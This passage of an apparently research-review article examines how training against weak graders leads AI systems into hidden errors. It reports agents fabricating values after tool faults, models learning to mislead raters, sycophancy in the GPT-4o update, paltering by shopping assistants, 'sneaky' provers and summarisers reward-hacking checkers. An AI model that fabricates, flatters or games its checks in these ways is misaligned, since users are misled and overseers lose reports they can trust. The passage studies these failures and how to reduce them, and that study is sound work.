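| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% | 8% |

Haiku's quiet share is nearly twice that of the larger Llama, although the two fabricated almost equally often and Haiku was more accurate. DeepSeek-V4 was about as accurate as Haiku but fabricated less than a third as often, so greater ability does not necessarily mean more hidden errors. Both are finished products, so the gap between them is not evidence about the effect of training.

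The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of agent. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication, compared with 15.3% when the computer denied permission. Of the runs with denied permission, 78.1% ended in an honest failure. In one run with partial data, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750. The fabrication rate when data is actually missing is probably higher than 38.3%, since the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 partial-data runs, for instance when the table had only one row.

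Different faults affected different tools, which might explain part of the gap. Kaynar and colleagues therefore kept the tool and the point in the run the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, about 20% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial. The smallest Llama did so in 37% and 33%, so a clear error message is of little use to an agent that can't act on it.

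"Fabricated" is a harsh word for many of these errors. The study applies it to any wrong or unsupported value that an agent presents as fact, including a correct sum of incomplete data, where the agent has made a quiet error but hasn't invented anything. An extra instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value helps separate the two. With this instruction, fabrication fell from about 15% to 6% after a permission error, which the agents had seen, but went from 38% to 40% with partial data, where they had not noticed a failure.

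Kaynar and colleagues also removed the written reasoning that the agents produce before each action. Accuracy barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and the share of failures that were quiet rose from about 32% to 47%. Removing the reasoning therefore turned loud errors into quiet ones without any training.

### A wrong count with no error message

Someone might notice that a table is missing half its rows, but they would have almost no chance of noticing the faults studied in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026). An API is an interface through which one program requests data from another. Some APIs ignore any part of a request that they don't recognise and then report success. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi sent requests with plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research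 APIs, and ten returned the unfiltered count without a warning. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of the correct 4,225.

In the main experiment, agents had to find out how many of 400 records met two or three conditions. The API returned only a number, and the researchers made it misapply the conditions in the same way on every call. Seven models with published weights gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs.

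Extra queries can expose many such faults. Suppose a catalogue has 100 tumour samples, of which 60 passed quality control. The number that passed plus the number that did not should equal the number of tumour samples. An API that ignores the quality condition returns 100 for all three queries, so the first two counts add up to 200 instead of 100. Dip and colleagues had the software around the model run this check automatically and compared several ways to use the result.

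| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, faulty API | Correct answers, working API |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn the model and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had little effect. The models' stated confidence did fall, from 1.00 on working APIs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so a careful reader could have spotted some of them. Adding permission to give no number had a much larger effect, as it did for unanswerable questions, but permission without the check had none, because the models had no reason to use it.

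Newer commercial models had the same problem. Without the check, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of runs with a fault, more than the average of the seven open models. A warning cut that to 11.3%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, the rate was 59.0% without a warning and 63.2% with one.

Withholding the count prevented wrong answers mainly because the agents declined to answer. With the faulty API, only 2.4% of answers were correct, and nearly all the rest were "cannot be determined". An explicit error helped more on real APIs. The researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for nine public APIs. The agents answered correctly 3.5% of the time and wrongly 89.8% of the time. When the software rejected the unknown name with an error message, 70.8% of answers were correct and 21.0% were wrong. The message gave the agents a reason to look for the right name, and they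 often found it. Code that suppresses errors deprives the next program or person of that chance to correct the mistake.

### Training on one known fault

Dip and colleagues also trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B, to handle one fault, in which the API ignores the last condition. This is the part of these agent studies most relevant to training. Both models received the result of the automatic check as a warning. One version of each model learned from examples to refuse when the check failed, and another learned to repair the count. A third version of Phi-4-mini was trained with reinforcement learning that penalized false equations.

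The table shows the proportion of wrong answers. The first three columns of results use each model's most likely output. The last uses random sampling and covers only two of the five new faults.

| Model and training | Fault used in training | Five new faults | Consistent lie | Two new faults, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, before training | 100% | 73.3% | 100% | 72.8% |
| Phi-4-mini, refuse | 0% | 6.7% | 100% | 6.1% |
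| Phi-4-mini, repair | 0% | 45.3% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, reinforcement learning | 0% | 28.7% | 100% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B, refuse | 0% | 8.7% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Mistral-7B, repair | 0% | 42.0% | 100% | 81.7% |

(Mistral-7B could not use the tools before training, so it has no meaningful starting point.)

A developer who tested only these models' most likely outputs on the fault used in training would see no wrong answers, but the models differ widely on new faults. Refusal carried over well, presumably because declining to answer when the check fails is sound whatever the fault. Repair carried over badly, since a correction that suits one fault can produce a wrong number for another. Dip and colleagues conclude that repair training turned refusals into confident wrong answers. Phi-4-mini's sampled results fit that conclusion, with wrong answers rising from 72.8% to 90.0%. But wrong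 answers among its most likely outputs fell from 73.3% to 45.3%, so the training did not make every result worse.

Software that repairs counts without any model has the same weakness. The researchers built such a program and tested it on six kinds of fault it was not designed for. It returned a wrong count marked as verified in 49 of 216 cases.

The evidence on the effect of outcome-based rewards is thinner than it appears from the table. The refusing and repairing versions learned by imitation. Only one version used reinforcement learning, on a very small model, and its training may not have rewarded outcomes alone because it penalised false equations. Its results fell between those of the other two. The comparison is better evidence that training a model to refuse or repair affects what happens when an unfamiliar fault appears.

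The "consistent lie" is a fault the researchers designed to pass the check. If 60 of 100 tumour samples passed quality control, an API with this fault might report that 80 passed and 20 did not. The counts still add up to 100, and no warning appears. Every version of both models that could use the tools reported the false count every time. Checking every condition in the request caught only 2.8% of these cases. More training on the API's replies would not help, for the reason Moya and colleagues gave about training records. Someone would have to count the samples from another source to find the error.

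## Human raters who approve more wrong answers

When no program can check an output, developers often rely on human raters, who seldom have time to redo the work. The *Nature* study of chat models left open whether training makes each wrong answer more convincing to raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this. After training, the models were right about as often as before, but raters approved many more of the wrong outputs. (This group is different from the Wen and colleagues who studied mathematical reasoning.) A later examination of the study's code found faults that change the meaning of much of this result.

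### Three ways to score an answer

The study distinguishes three scores for the same output. *True correctness* is whether the output is right according to the best available check. *Human judgement* is whether a rater with limited time thinks it is right. The *training proxy* is an automatic score used in place of the rater's, because having a person rate every output during training would cost too much. Training raises the proxy score. If the proxy shares the raters' weaknesses, their approval may rise too, even if correctness does not.

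One of the two tasks used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the right answer, and the wrong option was the incorrect answer with the most votes. The other task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

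For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models as proxies. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, raters mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this proxy and the raters was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between raters.

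Despite the study's title, the programming model learned from weak tests rather than human feedback. People judged the results afterwards.

The starting models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters each, had first learned to imitate good answers. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to reading questions, with access to the passage and three minutes for each. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of a model had produced an output.

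| Task and proxy | Verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate | Change in approval | Change in quiet rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points | about +11 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points | about +8 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points | about +14 points |

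The last column is a calculation from the published figures. Let $A$ be the proportion of outputs that raters approve, $E$ the proportion they misjudge and $C$ the proportion that are correct. Adding $A$ and $E$ counts every correct output once and every approved wrong output twice, so

$$\text{quiet rate}=\frac{A+E-C}{2}.$$

Correctness barely changed, so the column is calculated with $C$ held constant. On that assumption, nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong outputs, and accepted outputs were more likely to be wrong in all three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters approved fewer correct answers than before, and their verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

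These results are unlikely to come from a quirk of the questions or the raters. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the comparison, made more mistakes with the trained model. Raters also put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). Greater ability cannot explain the change, because the models had hardly become more accurate.

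### Programs that passed the raters' own tests

Wrong programs from the starting model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests a rater typically tried. In one pair of wrong programs, only the trained model's fooled the rater, even though it passed just 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's.

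Wen and colleagues suggest that the model learned to predict and exploit human tests. But the raters wrote easy tests, so the reward favoured programs that pass easy tests, and this simpler explanation may be enough.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled loops and conditions. Raters who could not follow the logic relied even more on their tests.

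Third, obvious exceptions became rarer. In one problem, a cinema clerk starts with no change and sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people, each holding a 25-, 50- or 100-rouble note. The program must work out whether the clerk can give everyone a ticket and the right change. The starting model's program looked up the notes of the previous two customers without checking that there had been two, and raters spotted the flaw at once. The trained model's program included such a check and passed all five of the rater's tests, but it was still wrong. A short test could easily miss a mistake in this problem. For example, a program that didn't count three 25-rouble notes as change for a 100 would still give the right answer for most short queues.

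On the reading task, both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence. The starting model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model was more consistent. For a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree.

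In an experiment reported in an appendix, the researchers rewarded true correctness instead of a proxy, which for programming meant passing all of a problem's tests. Raters judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in the main study. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxies. This is close to the comparison of weak and strong tests that the studies of patches and test gaming lacked. The result suggests that the cause is the weak tests rather than outcome-based training as such.

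When training on the reading task rewarded correctness, better answers did not reliably win more approval from raters. The reward did not depend on the arguments, which remained unconvincing, so raters often answered that they were unsure.

### The story that the grader never saw

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work and found that their trained reading models gave the same letter in about 98% of answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that came with the original code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

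A possible reason is that the training code cut every story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument.

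A model that has read only the first page of a story might be asked why a captain abandons his ship in the last scene. The model has no way to find out, and the reward model cannot distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. Training can therefore make the argument sound better but can hardly improve the answer.

Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% as reward increased.

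A further run kept the new model and instructions but left the missing text out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but in this run the information was missing and reward hacking, as they define it, did not occur. The new model or the new instructions must have mattered too. Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, whereas the original finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A model that stays at chance but argues more persuasively would fit that finding.

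Only human raters could settle that point, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain the models with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task, partly because each run needed eight powerful processors for about three days. They found that the programming set-up cut off the ends of about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

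The original researchers replied that they had limited the reward models' information deliberately, because real raters have a similar limit: they have no time to check a long source. They also said that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they had never prompted the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded them for it.

The reply is partly right, because five thousand tokens take about fifteen minutes to read and a rater with three minutes could read only part of the story. But a rater can search the story for a quotation, which the reward models could not do. The original paper also presents its method as a standard form of RLHF and never discusses the cuts, although an appendix table of the task-specific reward model's inputs does not include the story. A developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the source from both the model and its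 grader.

Nobody has challenged the human measurements themselves. They are good evidence that training against a grader that lacks information can produce arguments that mislead people, even people who can read the source. This fits the proof by Lang and colleagues, which also concerns raters who see only part of what happened. The reading experiments no longer give much support to the much stronger claim that ordinary RLHF misleads raters, and the one repaired run is evidence against it.

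The programming result is more convincing. About two-thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and two easy tests are a realistic example of a weak check. The version rewarded for passing all the tests misled raters much less, presumably under the same length limits, so those limits are unlikely to be the main cause. But this is evidence about weak tests and has little bearing on human feedback.

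### A shop assistant that always says yes

Customers who rate a shop assistant straight after a conversation also lack information, because they have not yet used what they bought. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation in *RLHS*. Their assistant, a Llama model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, could see a table of features for three products, such as the resolution of three televisions, but the customer had to ask about them. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and chose the better of two conversations, and the researchers trained the assistant to produce the kind it preferred. During training, the customer's satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

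*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by mostly the same researchers, counted such claims. The title uses philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. In each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the assistant's table listed the feature the customer wanted as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent, or left it out. The table below shows what Llama 3 8B told the customer before and after training.

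| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature | Was uncertain | Denied the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The middle row is one of the clearest examples of hidden errors replacing visible ones. When the information was missing, the assistant had usually admitted that it did not know, but after training it usually claimed that the product had the feature. The three situations were equally common in the test, so we can also calculate how often the assistant's claims that a product had the feature were false or unsupported. That share rose from about 27% before training to 61% afterwards.

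The model seems to have retained the facts. Liang and colleagues also gave it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it assigned to each answer as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is $1-|r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between those probabilities and the model's explicit claims. The index is 0 when the claims follow the probabilities exactly and 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised it by about 0.29.

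Such a probability may not count as a "belief". Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including Fluri, argue in *Position* (2026) that many studies of deception and sycophancy read too much into a model's behaviour because they use vague concepts and weak tests of causation. The table does not depend on this probability, because it compares what the assistant said with what its own information showed.

Some of the new errors were *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literal truths, for instance by praising an investment fund's past returns and leaving out its high risks. A fact-checker who looked only for false sentences would miss them. Paltering became much more common in the shop after training, and the estimated harm to the customer from each instance nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on a scale where a suitable purchase at the best price is worth 1 and an unsuitable one is worth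 −1.

Paltering (misleading with true statements) and three other kinds of misleading language rose by 27 to 58 points in the shopping scenarios, but by only 8 to 10 points in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. An AI judge counted the instances, and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

As in the reading experiments, the rater could not check the claims, so the results don't show what RLHF does when raters are well informed. But the set-up is less artificial, since real customers do rate conversations before they know how things turned out.

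### Thumbs up

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

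OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes had weakened another reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but it did well in trials with users, and OpenAI released it.

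Users had therefore approved the model twice based on their immediate reactions, during training and again before release. Once the model was public, people complained within days. A person may see nothing wrong with a single flattering reply, but the pattern is obvious across many. The evidence for the cause is OpenAI's own account, because the company has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the new signal. That account is still better evidence about commercial practice than an experiment on a small model. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the reading experiments, accept that training on users' feedback has led real products to mislead people.

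Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training should have this effect. They start from the ideal policy, which reweights outputs by $e^{r/b}$ (a smaller $b$ means stronger training). Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a proportion $p$ of its replies. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/b}$ over the replies that agree and $m_0$ the average over those that don't. Training then changes the proportion that agree by

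$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

If the model agrees 20% of the time before training, and raters' bias gives agreement one extra point of reward, training with $b=1$ raises the rate of agreement to about 40%. A model that never agrees before training ($p=0$) still never agrees afterward.

Training can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average than agreeing replies. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, which is exceptionally charming, scores 5. Agreeing replies then average 0.5. Gentle training, with $b=10$, lowers their share slightly, from 20% to 19.4%. But stronger training, with $b=1$, raises it to 59%, because the exponential weights the few charming replies very heavily. A developer who checked only average rewards, or tried only gentle training, would expect sycophancy to fall.

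Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising while changing the rest of the training as little as possible. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. However, they define sycophancy in terms of agreement with false beliefs, so someone has to know which of the users' beliefs are false.

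### How little raters notice

Two small studies from 2026 suggest that raters are unreliable even before training can exploit their errors. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the reply they had rejected. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps. One had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

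This shows that people can readily justify a judgement they never made, so a rater's sensible explanation is weak evidence that the rating was sound. The 91% figure is not an error rate for ordinary rating work, where nobody swaps the replies.

Wu also reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing 10% of them lowered the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Reversing half left no information in the labels, and picking the reply that the reward model scored highest then worked no better than picking one at random. Yet the scores of the chosen replies kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the replies were steadily improving.

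In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 pairs of sessions and judged from the text alone whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to do its work or had only claimed to. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 responses that had complied. The task was deliberately hard, and their mistake was the opposite of approving too much. But both mistakes reflect the same lack of information, since an honest report and a false one can read alike.

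Neither study trained a language model against its raters, so they show an opportunity for quiet errors and not an increase in them.

### Ratings after the fact, and answers that are easier to check

If raters approve wrong answers because they judge too early, one remedy is to ask them later. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A simulated customer talks to the assistant, decides what to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and only then rates the conversation. The outcome depends on the product, not on the assistant's claims about it, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

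The researchers tested the resulting model with 200 people. Half talked to an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the other half to one trained on ratings given in hindsight.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
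| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why ordinary feedback misses the problem, since people liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. Both models came from outcome-based training on the same task, so the timing of the feedback probably caused the difference. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios and did not include the untrained model.

On a hallucination benchmark where higher scores are better, the starting model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the hindsight version scored 0.50. The dishonesty learned in the shop hardly carried over to this test, and hindsight training seems to have helped a little. Hindsight training is easiest to apply where a simulation can supply the outcome, as a table of product features does here. Simulating the results of legal advice would be much harder, and a poor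 simulation could reward bad advice even though the assistant would have no incentive to flatter the user.

Another approach is to train models to write solutions that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model in turn. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model learned to write wrong solutions that fooled it. Repeating this made the verifier harder to fool. As training progressed, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful model's solutions, though no person took part in the training.

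Human raters became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. This is independent evidence that a model trained to get errors past an automatic checker can get them past people too, although here the researchers rewarded the deception on purpose. The helpful model's results show that the same kind of pressure can also make good work easier to recognise, which rewarding correctness alone failed to do in the reading experiments. But the verifier must be trained on solutions already known to be right or wrong, so the method does not transfer directly to essays or advice, where developers depend most on human raters.

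Looking inside the model has been less successful. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It worked very well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs that had misled the raters.

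## Summaries that read well and misstate the source

People usually read a summary because they don't want to read the source, so they seldom notice when the two disagree. A summary is *faithful* if the source supports every claim in it. Suppose a medical paper contains the first of these sentences and a summary of it contains the second:

> Among 120 adults with mild asthma, the new inhaler halved the number of attacks over six weeks.

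> The new inhaler halves the number of asthma attacks.

The second sentence is clear and grammatical, and a reader can't tell from it that a qualifier is missing. A doctor who reads only the summary might prescribe the inhaler to a child with severe asthma. The inhaler may well work for children too, but the summary is still unfaithful because the paper doesn't cover them. A summary can also be faithful but so incomplete that it is nearly useless, as in "Researchers tested an inhaler."

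Researchers have rewarded summarisers with several different checkers since 2017, and the failures changed with the checker.

### Rewarding shared words

ROUGE scores measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a model on news articles. One learned to predict the next word of the reference summaries, one learned by reinforcement learning to raise its ROUGE score, and one did both. Five people then rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on scales from 1 to 10.

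| Training | ROUGE-1 score | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the best ROUGE score was the hardest to read. Its summary of a Formula 1 report included the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and still scored higher than the other two versions' summaries of the same report. In this case, the outcome-based reward added errors that any reader would notice.

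Word prediction made the text readable again, but the summaries could still misstate the source. The combined version's summary of the same report included the claim that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In fact, Jenson Button had failed to start the one race in Bahrain, and the 11 races were those since Hamilton collided with his real team-mate in Belgium. Paulus and colleagues asked people about readability and relevance but not accuracy, so their study doesn't show whether such errors became more common.

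### People as the checker

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a reward model. They collected 60,000 human choices, each among four summaries of a Reddit post or news article, and used these choices to train GPT-2, an early language model. The instructions told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles.

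The researchers also read 30 summaries of each type from each model and counted those that made only supported statements.

| Training | Accurate, Reddit posts | Accurate, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation of reference summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

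Human feedback, an outcome-based reward, taught one model to copy sentences from the source. Copied sentences are dull but usually still true, so the model went from usually misstating the source to rarely doing so, which removed many hidden errors. The same reward hardly helped the model that had first learned to imitate reference summaries, which kept paraphrasing and often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from the copying.

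Labellers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a warning. They suspected that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, which is much quicker than checking its claims.

The following year, the same research group addressed this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) by training labellers more thoroughly, answering their questions and monitoring their judgements. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. After training on human feedback, the largest new model, with 6.7 billion parameters, copied no more from Reddit posts than it had after imitation training alone.

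Labellers also rated accuracy from 1 to 7. Any unsupported statement limited a summary to 5, and only a summary with nothing misleading in it could score 7. Human feedback improved ratings for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, with the largest gain in coverage. This is good evidence that human feedback can make summaries more faithful without copying. The posts were short enough to read in full, unlike the long stories in the later experiment on misled raters. However, labellers supplied both the training data and the ratings, so an error they tended to overlook would not show up in either.

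Labellers did catch some subtle errors. A news article described how an airline removed a crying toddler and her parents from a plane. The smaller of two models trained on human feedback wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified", without saying that this was the airline's own claim. Labellers gave this summary a 4 for accuracy. They gave the larger model's summary, which attributed the claim to the airline, a 7.

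As Stiennon and colleagues remark, a reader can easily notice an inaccurate summary of a news article by reading the article, but a reader who does so no longer needs the summary.

They also tested the effect of optimising too hard against a reward model by training several versions against an earlier one, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. As the penalties weakened, labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher reward model scores went with lower human ratings. For a post about a broken fridge, the most heavily optimised version wrote, "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about a flatmate's rent and an idle colleague also mentioned a "reasonable compromise", although the human-written summaries of these posts mention none. A stock claim that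 fits almost any dispute could easily mislead readers if it were well written, but here the spelling alone would alert them.

### Rewarding support from the source

A reward can also target faithfulness directly. One text *entails* another if anyone who accepts the first should accept the second, and researchers have trained classifiers to recognise entailment. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded a summariser based on the probability such a classifier gave that the article entailed the summary. A penalty kept the summariser close to its starting point.

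They worked mainly with XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and earlier researchers had found that the article supported only about 20% of these sentences. A model that imitates them learns to add plausible details, so here imitation produced hard-to-notice errors before any training on reward.

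For comparison, the researchers trained another model to imitate only the reference summaries that the classifier accepted. Three people judged each method's summaries of 100 articles and answered "no" if the article did not support every part of the summary. The last three columns below are calculated from the published figures, with the classifier as the checker and the human verdicts as the truth, assuming that the classifier accepted every summary that people accepted. If it rejected any of those, all three values would be higher.

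| Training | Classifier accepted | People accepted | Quiet share | Quiet rate | Risk of an accepted summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 50% | 37% | 57% |
| Imitation, filtered examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 63% | 43% | 58% |
| Entailment reward, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 72% | 44% | 53% |
| Entailment reward, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 88% | 38% | 40% |

Under the reward with the weaker penalty, an accepted summary became much less likely to be wrong, and the quiet rate hardly changed. The proportion of summaries that the classifier rejected fell by 31 percentage points and the proportion that people accepted rose by 29, so on balance faithful summaries replaced nearly all of the errors that disappeared. The quiet share makes this reward look harmful because nearly all the remaining errors were ones that the classifier missed. Filtered imitation used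 the same classifier and left the risk of error in an accepted summary about the same. The human figures have margins of about five points, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

Along with this gain, the summaries lost detail, and their average length fell from 21.7 words to 17.7. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries on which the classifier changed its verdict during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had used a broader description, such as saying that two astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The loss didn't seem to matter much to readers, who judged that 78% of the new summaries captured the important points, compared with 62% before. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the reference summaries. The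 researchers call this reward hacking, because a short summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Most raters still found unsupported content in 39 of the 100 summaries from the best version. In 28 of these, the model had added a small detail, such as a name, number or place. One article mentioned a man called Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so more training against it could not remove them. It may have relied on facts from its own training instead of the article.

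Roit and colleagues also ran their classifier on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published from a model trained with human feedback. It accepted 94.6% of them, compared with 94.1% of the summaries from Roit's imitation-trained model, although the human-feedback summaries were about a third longer. By this measure, human feedback added content without adding unsupported claims, but the classifier is lenient and both scores are close to its maximum.

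In each of these studies, the remaining faults were ones the checker didn't penalise. ROUGE allowed broken sentences, the first labellers' instructions allowed copying, and the classifier allowed an unsupported job title. Researchers noticed the broken sentences and the copying immediately and changed their methods, but finding the unsupported job title required comparing the summary with the article. Developers who repeatedly fix whatever looks wrong could therefore end up with mostly hidden errors, even if no single round of training favours such errors.

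### Scientific findings that become too broad

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for dropped qualifiers like the one in the inhaler example. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as general if it described a whole category without a quantity, reported a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One paper had found that the drug dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

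Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a general conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's summaries of those abstracts contained one when the researchers simply asked for a summary.

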